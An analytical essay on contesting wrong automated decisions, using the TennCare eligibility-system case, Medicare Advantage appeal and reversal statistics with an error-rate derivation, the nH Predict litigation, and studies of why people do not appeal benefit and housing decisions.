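# Contestability of automated decisions: where errors go uncorrected, and what deployers should have to do about it

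## What it takes to correct a wrong automated decision

Contestability is the practical ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed if it is wrong. The term comes up most often when a government agency or company uses software to decide, or help decide, who keeps a benefit, who gets a visa, which posts stay online or who can borrow. An organisation that uses software in this way is a deployer, as distinct from the developer that built the system. An adverse decision is one that denies, removes or restricts something. Some systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data, but many others apply fixed rules written by a programmer or check one database against another. Whatever the technology, a person who gets a wrong decision needs a way to have it corrected. This is the correction channel, and it has six steps: notice, reasons,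 evidence, filing, review and remedy.

An ordinary case from Tennessee shows how the links work. DiJuana Davis and her five children had health cover through TennCare, the state's branch of Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2019 TennCare moved its records into a new computer system, the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which applies written eligibility rules that the consultancy Deloitte coded. During the move, TennCare merged the Davis family's file with another family's because both had the same case number in the old system, and this left the wrong address in TEDS. TennCare posted its requests for information there and received no reply, and on 26 August 2019 TEDS ended cover for all six of them. These facts come from *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a class action on behalf of people who had lost cover, decided by the U.S. District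 Court for the Middle District of Tennessee.

### The six links

To contest a decision, a person must first learn of it while there is still time to act. Davis learned of hers only because she happened to phone TennCare's call centre three days later. Another mother in the same case, Samantha Turner, found out from her son's paediatrician that he had no insurance, some eight months after he lost it. TennCare closed her appeal as too late, because its rules gave people 40 days to appeal from the date on the notice, whether or not the notice arrived.

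The person also needs to know which fact counted against them and under which rule. Until December 2022, every TennCare notice ending someone's coverage cited a 95-page compendium of eligibility rules instead of the rule that applied. More than 179,000 people received one. The notices also stated that TennCare had considered the person for different kinds of coverage. The court found this misleading because programming errors meant that TEDS had not consistently checked some of them. Kimberly Noe, whose brother Michael Hill lost his coverage, read that statement and assumed that TennCare had already checked the category he qualified under. A false reason can do more harm than no reason because it steers people away from the point they should dispute.

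Correcting a wrong decision takes evidence that it is wrong. Carlissa Caudill, who has severe lung disease, qualified for TennCare because she received Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit. TennCare sent her a questionnaire that did not ask about it. She answered the questions and wrote her illnesses in the margin, but her first appeal was closed on the ground that she had not supplied the facts. TennCare restored her cover only after lawyers wrote to point out the benefit, which it then confirmed from Social Security records. Sometimes nobody can produce the evidence. Citron's 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process* describes benefit systems in Colorado and Texas that kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each result), so even caseworkers could not trace an error in a person's file.

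Next, the person has to be able to file the challenge. When Davis phoned, the representative told her that she could only submit a new application, which the court noted was untrue. TennCare trained its call staff to suggest reapplying to anyone who had missed the deadline, even people who might have had a good excuse. Davis phoned again on 4 September and filed an appeal. Timing also matters because people who appealed to TennCare within 20 days kept their cover until the appeal ended, an arrangement that lawyers call suspensive effect. TennCare told Davis that she would not keep hers.

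Review means that someone with the power to change the decision looks at what the person is disputing. It may be internal, by the organisation that made the decision, or independent, by a court, tribunal or other outside body. TennCare resolved about 70% of appeals at an early internal stage. Its own lawyers then screened the rest for a "valid factual dispute" and could close a case before a judge heard it. The court held that this screening denied people hearings they were legally entitled to.

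The last step is to remedy the harm, which restoring a benefit may not do. On 17 October 2019, after looking into Davis's complaint about the address, TennCare accepted that it had made a mistake, restored the family's cover and backdated it to fill the 52-day gap. Backdated cover could pay bills from the gap, but Davis had been unable to have a medically necessary operation, which TennCare had already approved, while she was uninsured. By the time the cover came back, she was pregnant and the operation was no longer possible. The court found that she went on to suffer significant complications that the surgery would have prevented.

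Davis won, but the channel still failed her. It failed at notice, nearly failed at filing, and delivered its remedy too late to be of much use. Every step has to work, because strength in one does not make up for failure in another. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) sorts failed challenges in a similar way. A person may get no reason; get a reason but no means of testing it; have evidence but nowhere to take it; reach a forum that has no standards for deciding; or win and see nothing corrected. Each failure needs its own repair, and Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on the first. The list does not cover Davis's first problem, notice, because it starts with someone who already knows about the decision.

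### Contestability and the ideas close to it

*Contestability*, Bellovin's lecture slides on what the law requires, traces a version of contestability in American law to *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court case that predates the term. New York City had stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing, and the Court ruled in his favor. It held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required that people in his position have a chance to be heard and to see the evidence against them.

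Citron argued that automation undermines this guarantee without anyone repealing it. A hearing is worth little if the notice explains nothing, or if the hearing officer presumes that the computer is right. She also argued that programmers change the law when they translate it into code, and that no one outside can see them do it. Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the argument from coded rules to predictive scores in *The Scored Society*, and called for a meaningful opportunity to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorise people. Deirdre Mulligan and colleagues, whose work Stewart builds on, argued that contestability requires more than transparency. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observed that American proposals dealt mostly with systems as a whole and with precautions taken in advance. They called for an individual right to contest as well, modelled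 on due process.

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a report on government systems that followed a workshop in January 2024, defines contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". The word "effectively" excludes appeals that exist only in the regulations, and it also distinguishes contestability from several things that people often mistake for it.

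Transparency about how a system works helps, but according to Bellovin's slides, access to source code is not enough, partly because one would also need the training data and even developers struggle to understand what AI systems produce. In simpler systems, the problem often lies outside the code, such as in a person's records. If TennCare had published every eligibility rule in TEDS, Davis still would not have known that her file contained a stranger's address.

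An explanation gives the reasons for a decision. In Stewart's example, a person hears that "your risk score was 0.73". They understand the decision but cannot check the score, try other inputs or produce evidence against it. Explanations go only from the organisation to the person, and the organisation chooses what they include.

Recourse is what a person can change to get a better decision next time. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of high debts, paying off the debts is recourse, while showing that they belong to somebody else is contestation. Advice about recourse assumes the first decision was correct, so it can mislead victims of an error. After TennCare closed Caudill's first appeal, a representative suggested that she reapply. She did so twice, and TennCare turned her down both times on the same false ground.

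Human oversight puts one of the deployer's employees in the process, but the person affected by the decision does not control whether that employee looks, or at what. Landau and colleagues describe a loan officer who may approve only applicants with credit scores above 580. If the officer refuses an applicant who scores 580, the software has in effect made the decision. Overseers can also miss information that their usual screen does not show. In 2023 a TennCare employee moved towards ending coverage for Patrick Guyton, a disabled man who was still eligible, because the usual place in TEDS did not show the marker for his category. The employee should have looked elsewhere in the system but did not.

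### Why contestability can be called a safety property

Every decision system makes mistakes. Landau and colleagues trace them to bad training data, code that does not match the law, wrong information about an individual, and people misreading the machine's output. They add that a tool that works on probabilities will get some percentage of cases wrong even when everyone uses it properly. The harm therefore depends on how many errors occur, how many are caught and undone, and how quickly. Suppose one agency wrongly cuts off 1,000 people and restores 900 of them within a week, while another wrongly cuts off 300 and restores none. The second agency has the more accurate system but leaves three times as many people wrongly cut off. Safety engineers count detection and recovery as part of a system's safety, alongside prevention. For decisions about people, much of that detection and recovery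 happens through the correction channel.

Automation makes this more pressing because its errors repeat. Citron found that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Such a rule excludes every patient over the limit, in every county, until someone changes it. TEDS made a similar error in January 2019, when the transfer of records put Michael Hill and another enrollee, Kerry Vaughn, in the same wrong category on the same day. Human errors tend to be more scattered. A caseworker who misreads a rule harms the people on one caseload, and a claimant who tries again may get a different caseworker who reads it correctly. But a bad training manual or a shared prejudice can make a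 whole office err in the same direction.

Repetition also raises the value of each correction. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing the interest at stake and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government, a test set in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Citron pointed out that this test goes wrong with software if a judge looks at one case at a time. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a faulty rule, and each wrong denial costs a family $2,000. For a single family, the expert costs far more than the error. But once a programmer has fixed the rule, applying the fix to the next case costs almost nothing, so the proper comparison is between $50,000 and $2,000 times the number of families the rule would have wrongly denied. The savings exceed the expert's fee at the 26th family. Extra hearings for human decisions bring no such saving, because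 the agency must pay for each hearing again.

Some errors are visible only to the people they affect. Citron observed that if a terrorist got past the "No Fly" list, which the US government uses to keep suspects off aircraft, officials might study the matching program and repair it, but if the program flagged a four-year-old they probably would not. In the TennCare case, the court found that the agency had no way of knowing which people it had sorted into the wrong household, and that it relied on them to appeal or reapply. This sometimes worked. The experiences of Caudill and others led TennCare in 2020 to start asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that someone's federal benefit had stopped before relying on that information to deny cover. But the fault that ended Davis's cover had also sent the warnings to the wrong house. Any safety argument for contestability has to allow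 for the fact that complaints will miss errors that keep people from noticing them.

Some writers justify contestability by legitimacy or fairness rather than safety. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats contestation as a condition of rightful authority, separate from how well a system performs. Drawing on research into procedural justice, Abiri argues that people accept decisions, including ones that go against them, when they can question them before an impartial reviewer and get an answer they can follow. On this view, people would be entitled to a review even if the system made no errors. Stewart also bases the case for better access to evidence on fairness rather than a promise of better outcomes. Landau and colleagues put fairness first too, and treat the discovery of systemic errors through challenges as an additional benefit. They call contestability a requirement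 where government makes decisions about individuals.

The two views agree about most real cases, since Abiri too wants remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule behind it. They differ in edge cases. An agency that audited its own files every night and silently restored everyone it had wrongly cut off would do very well on safety while giving nobody a hearing. Safety reasoning would also let a deployer with a very low error rate argue that an appeals office would prevent too little harm to justify its cost. The fairness view rules out that argument, and it is the better guide to what the individual is owed. It is less useful for judging whether a channel works, because a courteous, well-explained process can leave most wrong decisions uncorrected, and finding that out requires counting them.

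## What appeal and reversal rates show

Organisations rarely count the wrong decisions they have left in force, but they often publish appeal and reversal rates. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that someone formally challenges, and the reversal rate is the share of those challenges that change the decision wholly or partly in the challenger's favour. Some of the fullest figures come from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members are now in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed payment per member. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must agree to cover the care before they receive it.

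KFF, a health policy research organisation, compiled the insurers' returns for 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. These figures do not establish that four in five of all denials were wrong, or that patients and doctors accepted the nearly nine in ten they did not appeal. The returns contain only totals, so they do not separate denials in which software played a part from those that staff made unaided.

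### From two rates to an error rate

Let e be the share of adverse decisions that are wrong. Let a_w and a_c be the appeal rates for wrong and correct decisions, and let r_w and r_c be the rates at which reviewers reverse each kind on appeal. The appeal rate that outsiders can observe is then

A = e·a_w + (1 − e)·a_c

and the reversal rate they can observe is

R = [e·a_w·r_w + (1 − e)·a_c·r_c] / A

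Uncorrected error, the share of adverse decisions that were wrong and stayed in force, is

e·(1 − a_w·r_w)

Insurers report A and R, which gives two equations with five unknowns. They cannot be solved for e.

If we also assume that reviewers decide every appeal correctly (r_w = 1 and r_c = 0), the two rates put limits on e. Every reversal then corrects a wrong denial, so e is at least A·R. Every denial upheld on appeal was correct, so e is at most 1 − A·(1 − R). For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the lower limit is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9%, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.115 × 0.193, or about 98%. Patients appealed about 470,000 denials, of which insurers overturned about 380,000 and upheld about 90,000. The limits are far apart because nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, and the two rates are consistent with all of those being right or all being wrong.

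Each row of this table would produce exactly the 2024 figures:

| Share of denials that were wrong | Appeal rate for wrong denials | Appeal rate for correct denials | Uncorrected error, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 19% | 4.4% | 41% |
| 80.7% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 71% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the bottom row, where people with correct denials appeal as often as people with wrong ones. Usually they do not. A doctor has more reason to spend an afternoon on an appeal when the patient's file is strong. Illness may pull the other way, if the patients with the best cases are also the least able to fight. This distortion, which arises because people who appeal differ from people who do not, is the selection effect. If reviewers decide correctly, its size follows from the formulas:

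R / (1 − R) = [e / (1 − e)] × [a_w / a_c]

If people with wrong denials are ten times as likely to appeal as people with correct ones, a reversal rate of 80.7% corresponds to an error rate of about 29%.

The assumption that reviewers are always right is doubtful. If insurers sometimes reverse correct denials, the lower limit no longer holds, because every reversal could in principle be a concession rather than the correction of an error. If they sometimes uphold wrong denials, the upper limit no longer holds either.

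### What a random audit adds

A better estimate requires a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The US health department's Office of Inspector General took such a sample for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It drew 250 prior authorisation denials from those that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued between 1 and 7 June 2019. Three of the 250 were ineligible. Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules read the files and passed a case to a physician if it depended on medical need. If that physician thought the care was necessary, or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three had to agree before the inspector general counted the care as necessary.

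The reviewers concluded that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). That interval is far narrower than 9% to 98%, though it covers a single week in 2019. The 13.3% estimate is also far below what the reversal rate might suggest. An earlier study by the inspector general found that insurers overturned about 75% of the prior authorisation and payment denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016.

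By September 2019, three months after the denials, insurers had reversed some of the wrong ones, equal to 2.8% of all denials. About 10.5% of denials were still wrong and in force. Most of the reversals followed appeals. The sample contained only 33 wrong denials, but insurers reversed every one that was appealed, so the errors that remained were ones nobody had appealed.

The audit also gives some reason to doubt that every reversal corrects a mistake. In 2018, insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorisation requests and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or 5.7%. That is about twice the 2.8% of denials that the auditors judged both wrong and reversed. The gap could be due to chance, since the confidence interval around the 2.8% reaches 5.7%, or to appeals that took longer than three months. But insurers may also have reversed denials that the auditors would have accepted.

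The same doubt applies to 2024. If 13.3% of denials were still wrong that year and insurers decided every appeal correctly, patients must have appealed about 70% of the wrong denials and under 3% of the correct ones. That is hard to believe, because insurers had reversed only a fifth of the audited mistakes within three months. Either wrong denials had become more common by 2024, or insurers reversed many denials that an auditor would have let stand.

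The 13.3% figure also has weaknesses. One physician could find a service unnecessary, but it took three to find it necessary, which probably kept the figure down. The auditors also relied on records that insurers sent them. But some of the denials they counted may have been permissible. Insurers had applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and the inspector general could not tell from the official guidance whether this was allowed. KFF notes that, for coverage from 2024, insurers may not use prior authorisation to impose conditions stricter than traditional Medicare's.

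AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Wrong denials do make up less than 1% of all requests, but that figure doesn't measure how many denials were wrong. At the rate the auditors found, these 15 insurers would have refused about 85,000 valid requests over the year.

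The inspector general also sampled refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and found that 18.1% of them should have been paid (interval 11.7% to 26.8%). Some of the errors came from ordinary claims software with faulty rules. One insurer's misconfigured system failed to send certain claims to staff for checking and selected the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the fault only when the inspector general asked for the file, and reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests. The claim was for $108, so disputing it would hardly have been worth the effort.

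### Nursing facility denials and nH Predict

In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the HHS Office of Inspector General examined June 2024 requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, often after a hospital stay. The 19 insurers in the study cover 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for post-acute and long-term care.

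Together the insurers denied 12% of the requests, with individual rates from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers overturned 95% of those. Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, which is also the parent of one of the largest insurers. NaviHealth denied 14%, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% at other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97%. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's (*Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*).

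If those reversals were correct, between 17% and 99% of the denials were wrong. The inspector general concluded only that insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care, and expressed concern about the denials nobody had appealed.

NaviHealth also makes nH Predict, an algorithm at the centre of a lawsuit. LeadingAge, which represents care providers, attributes these denials to nH Predict in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, stating that naviHealth uses an algorithm to determine prior authorisations. The inspector general's summary contains no such statement.

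UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that uses past experience to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much function they will regain and where similar patients went afterwards. According to the memorandum, care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, use it to plan discharge and decide when to review whether a stay should continue. They can approve coverage but not deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who the company says decide without relying on the tool. The company also says coordinators have not used nH Predict in prior authorisation since May 2023. If so, it had no part in the admission denials of June 2024. No court has yet ruled on whether this account is true.

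The named plaintiffs' cases concern a different kind of decision, ending coverage for someone already in a facility. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) recounts the case of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

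The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) attributes a "90% error rate" to the nH Predict algorithm. This widely repeated figure is a reversal rate. BenefitsPRO (2023) reported that it refers to denials appealed to federal administrative law judges, who see only cases that people have pursued through earlier stages. The complaint puts the share of policyholders who appeal at roughly 0.2%. Healthcare Dive attributes that rate to a KFF analysis of denials in 2021, but does not tie it to Medicare Advantage, where patients appealed 11.5% of prior authorisation denials in 2024. Even if both figures were right for nH Predict, its error rate could be anywhere between 0.2% and 99.98%.

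The better evidence against UnitedHealth concerns timing and staff incentives. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers and found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to material submitted to the North Dakota Legislature (2025). UnitedHealth introduced nH Predict in July 2019, but naviHealth took over much of the reviewing at the same time, so the rise cannot be attributed to the tool alone. Potter, an industry critic, says naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Such a target could let a prediction influence decisions that physicians formally make.

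In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The breach of contract claim survived, which alleges that UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), of March, left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the tool works and what it was for, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

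### Why insurers reverse so many denials

KFF suggests that some requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the care, which the doctor then supplied on appeal. Whether such a denial counts as wrong depends on the definition of an error. The insurer correctly judged the file it had, but a patient who was entitled to the care went without it for a time.

Missing paperwork surely explains some reversals, but the inspector general's audit found that some insurers had asked for records they did not need, or already held, and denied care when the doctor did not send them. One refused Botox for a patient with incontinence, saying it lacked information about earlier treatment that was in the file. A patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a CT scan until the doctor sent more information and appealed, although the audit's physicians judged the original request sufficient.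 An appeal that succeeds after new documents arrive therefore does not prove that the original request lacked necessary information.

Another explanation is that Medicare Advantage has automatic external review. If an insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent review body without the patient having to file anything further. Medicaid managed care (the part of Medicaid that private insurers run) and the marketplace plans that individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act have no automatic external review. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of review makes Medicare Advantage insurers reconsider denials more carefully.

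According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace. The 67% can't be compared with the 80.7% for 2024 to show that reversals fell, because it covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers. KFF also had to weight it by the number of members, because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received. Weighting this way can change the result considerably. If two insurers have equal membership, and one overturns 40% of 100 appeals while the other overturns 90% of 1,900, weighting by members gives 65%, while counting the appeals gives 87.5%.

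Comparing the same company across markets removes some of the differences between insurers. Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 54% in the marketplace and at most 48% in Medicaid managed care, which is consistent with the inspector general's explanation. UnitedHealth fits less well because it overturned 81% in Medicaid managed care, which has no automatic independent review. Kaiser Permanente overturned only 40% in Medicare Advantage, where every upheld denial goes to the independent body. The markets also cover different patients and services, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the review.

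*The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, from the HHS Office of Inspector General, provides a closer test. This companion to the nursing facility study covers the same 19 insurers in the same month, under the same automatic review, but for two costlier kinds of care. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, and inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for instance after a stroke. The last column of the table applies the limits worked out above.

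| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Possible error rate, if insurers decided every appeal correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

Automatic review does not make insurers concede every case, but it may influence which ones they concede. KFF, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), notes that losing before the independent body lowers a plan's star rating, Medicare's published quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore prefer to concede those it gets. Conceding is also cheapest for nursing facility stays, for which traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 in 2023, compared with $24,000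 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for long-term care hospitals. But the reversal rates would look the same if insurers were more careless when they first reviewed nursing facility requests.

Careful reconsideration raises r_w and strategic concession raises r_c, so both increase the reversal rate even if the share of denials that were wrong stays the same. Both also help patients who appeal, which makes automatic review look valuable, but neither helps with the 82% of nursing facility denials that nobody challenged. Patients who win an appeal have still had to wait for care. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care after hospital by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they remain in hospital.

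### When few appeals succeed

The marketplace plans also publish figures on claims, which are bills for care already given. In *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), KFF counted about 85 million denied claims from providers in the insurers' networks. Members appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its published counts give 63%. On either figure, insurers reversed little more than a third. The error rate among all the denials could therefore be anywhere from about 0.1% to 99.8%.

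Hardly any of these cases reached an independent reviewer. A marketplace member whose appeal fails may have a right to independent review, but has to request it. Members filed at least 5,881 requests in 2024, which KFF puts at 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld. In Medicare Advantage, every upheld denial goes to independent review.

The lower reversal rate also doesn't show that marketplace insurers make better decisions. Only 5% of the reasons they gave for denying claims concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative problems such as duplicate or incomplete claims and 36% fell into an unexplained "other" category. Providers can often fix an administrative problem by resubmitting the claim. KFF's total leaves out claims that insurers denied at first and paid on resubmission, so those corrections never appear in the appeal figures. If a provider files a new claim instead,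 the old one still counts as a denial even after the insurer has paid. Easy mistakes may therefore be corrected before anyone appeals, leaving reviewers with harder or weaker cases.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had a low reversal rate too. Patients and providers appealed 6.4% of its prior authorisation denials in 2022, and 28.7% of the appeals succeeded. The success rate was 63.9% for medical equipment and 22.2% for certain hospital outpatient services. Reviewers may have been stricter about outpatient care, or the first decisions may have been more accurate, and the reversal rates alone don't show which.

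A low reversal rate can result from accurate decisions or from reviewers who repeat the original mistakes, and it makes the deployer look good in both cases. In one South African benefits scheme, for example, reviewers rejected 99% of appeals. Two agencies that each issue 1,000 denials, receive 100 appeals and reverse five will both report an appeal rate of 10% and a reversal rate of 5%, but they could leave very different numbers of wrong denials in force. Suppose the first agency wrongly denied ten people, five of them appealed, and reviewers reversed all five denials. That leaves five wrong denials in force. If the second wrongly denied 500 people, 50 of them appealed, and reviewers reversed only five of those denials, 495 remain. A random sample of the 900 denials that nobody appealed at each agency would soon reveal the difference, because about one in 180 would be wrong at the first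 agency and one in two at the second.

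## Why most people do not appeal

In the inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage, nobody had appealed any of the wrong denials still in force. Some people never learn that anyone made a decision about them. Others know about the decision but cannot understand it, lack the records to dispute it, miss the deadline, expect to lose, or fear what an official will do if they complain.

Estimates of how many people do not appeal depend on what one counts. The 0.3% appeal rate for marketplace claims includes denials that patients may never hear about, while surveys cover only people who noticed a denial. KFF (2023) surveyed 3,605 insured American adults, and 18% said their insurer had refused to pay for care they thought it covered. Only 15% of those people filed a formal appeal, according to Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues (2023) in *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health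 Insurance Claims*. But 84% did something about their biggest insurance problem, such as phoning the insurer or asking a doctor for help.

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* (2026) estimates that about half of people appealed when their insurer refused to cover care a doctor had recommended. It draws on a 2025 survey that included 4,589 privately insured adults. Some respondents may have counted a doctor's resubmission as an appeal. One man in the accompanying focus groups, whose insurer had refused physiotherapy after shoulder surgery, planned to appeal by asking his therapist to reword the request. Two-thirds of the interviews came from a panel with a response rate of 2.5%. People who ignore survey invitations may well ignore letters from insurers too, so the estimate is probably too high.

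### Decisions people miss or cannot follow

Universal credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, runs through an online account. Software calculates much of each award by fixed rules, partly from earnings data that the tax authority sends automatically. *You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes, 2023), a study for the Child Poverty Action Group, reports that some decisions by the Department for Work and Pensions arrive as letters attached to messages in the claimant's online journal, where they look like any other message. The monthly payment statement is also a decision that claimants can challenge, but it shows their appeal rights only if they click a line at the bottom.

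Omissions are even harder to notice. One woman's son had been receiving a disability benefit for more than a year and a half before she learned that it entitled her to extra universal credit. Her statements listed what she was getting, but nothing told her what the department had left out.

American patients are often unsure whether they can challenge a decision. Pollitz and colleagues report that 69% of people with denied claims did not know whether they had appeal rights, and 86% did not know which government agency to call. In the same KFF survey, 40% of all insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or independent medical expert, 51% were unsure and 9% believed they did not. Marketplace members, who have to request that review themselves, were less likely to know about this right (34%) than people on Medicare (58%).

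### Missing records and missed deadlines

To check a demand for repayment, a universal credit claimant needs to compare the old award with the new one. But when the department revises a past award, the new statement replaces the old one in the account, so the claimant can no longer see the original award.

Deadlines cause trouble even for people who are trying to meet them. One claimant told Mears and Howes that his letter gave him a month from its date to respond, but had no date on it. Another notice, for a decision of 20 July 2022, set the deadline at 19 August when the law allowed until the 20th. Probably more damaging, the notices do not tell claimants that they can ask for a reconsideration up to 13 months after the decision if they have a good reason for the delay. Someone who finds the letter in the sixth week may conclude that it is too late.

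Claimants must normally ask the department to reconsider a decision before they can appeal to a tribunal, but a 2020 ruling, *PP v SSWP*, lets them appeal directly if the notice did not tell them about this requirement. Only claimants who know about the ruling, or have an adviser who does, can use it. Interviews and case reports like these show that the design has faults, but not how many claimants gave up because of them.

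### Expecting to lose

Many of the people who did not appeal told the Commonwealth Fund that they thought it would make no difference. Privately insured patients who think this are sometimes right. Among those who challenged a refusal of prior authorisation, 30% won the care their doctor had recommended, 25% got a different kind of care, and a third got nothing. Among those who challenged a refusal to pay for past care, 33% had the bill reduced or cancelled, though this figure is based on only about 200 people. If it is accurate, someone disputing a $1,000 bill would save at most about $330 on average, before counting the time spent on the phone.

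Delay also makes it harder to keep disputing a refusal. Among people who had challenged a payment refusal and received an answer, more than 60% waited a month or longer for it. Some people in the focus groups said their doctor's office threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors while they waited. Oscar, a man in his thirties, paid for his lab tests because he feared the dispute might hurt his credit record.

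### Housing applicants in India and the United States

Surveys rarely ask about fear of officials, but interviews can bring it out. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed 44 people in 2023 about getting land or housing from the state. Twenty were applicants from the Irula, an indigenous community with high rates of landlessness, in a largely rural area near Chennai, in southern India. They wanted a patta, the land deed a family needs before it can build a house under a government scheme. Another six had applied for or received housing help in two cities near Boston. The other 18, from both places, were officials, local leaders, housing authority staff, lawyers, case managers and coordinators at a non-governmental organisation. None of the services used algorithms, but the researchers chose housing because governments are developing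 software to allocate it.

Residents of one Indian village said their elected leader had pushed them down the queue for housing because they had not supported him. Several women said they could not speak well or courageously in front of officials, but they were still willing to contest decisions, usually as a group. In the Boston area, some people did not want to appeal at all. One woman from El Salvador said she didn't want to stir up trouble because she was an immigrant and grateful to be there.

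A housing authority refused a woman priority status. Her case manager understood the refusal and took her through an appeal, which she won. When researchers later asked her why the authority had turned her down, she still did not know, and she said she would not appeal again. *Contestability on the Margins*, the researchers' summary from Harvard CRCS, concludes that an explanation is "necessary" but "insufficient". Her case suggests that somebody has to understand the reason for a refusal, but it need not be the applicant.

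Some notices also never arrived. Boston-area applicants generally had 10 days to answer the housing authority, or it could remove them from a waiting list that took years to get through. One woman had checked on her application regularly for about a decade when staff told her that she was no longer on the list and should reapply. The authority sent letters by certified mail, which requires a signature. One employee waited a few extra days before sending refusals to people in homeless shelters, and used Google Translate for those she knew did not speak English, but she was not required to do either.

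Those who got through usually had someone helping them. In India, officials sometimes claimed that they had never received an application, so the NGO's coordinators told families to keep a dated copy and have officials sign it at each follow-up. If that failed, they could file a freedom of information request, take the papers to the head of the district, or have the lawyer threaten to go to court. Near Boston, lawyers asked for extensions and described people's circumstances in legal terms. A tenant facing the loss of housing help might apologise and promise that it would not happen again, while a lawyer would show that the tenant was being treated for anxiety and depression and that a doctor was reviewing the medication. The lawyer's version is a request for a reasonable accommodation, an adjustment that American disability law requires. Agencies are not supposed to insist on the phrase,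 but one lawyer said they might not respond without it.

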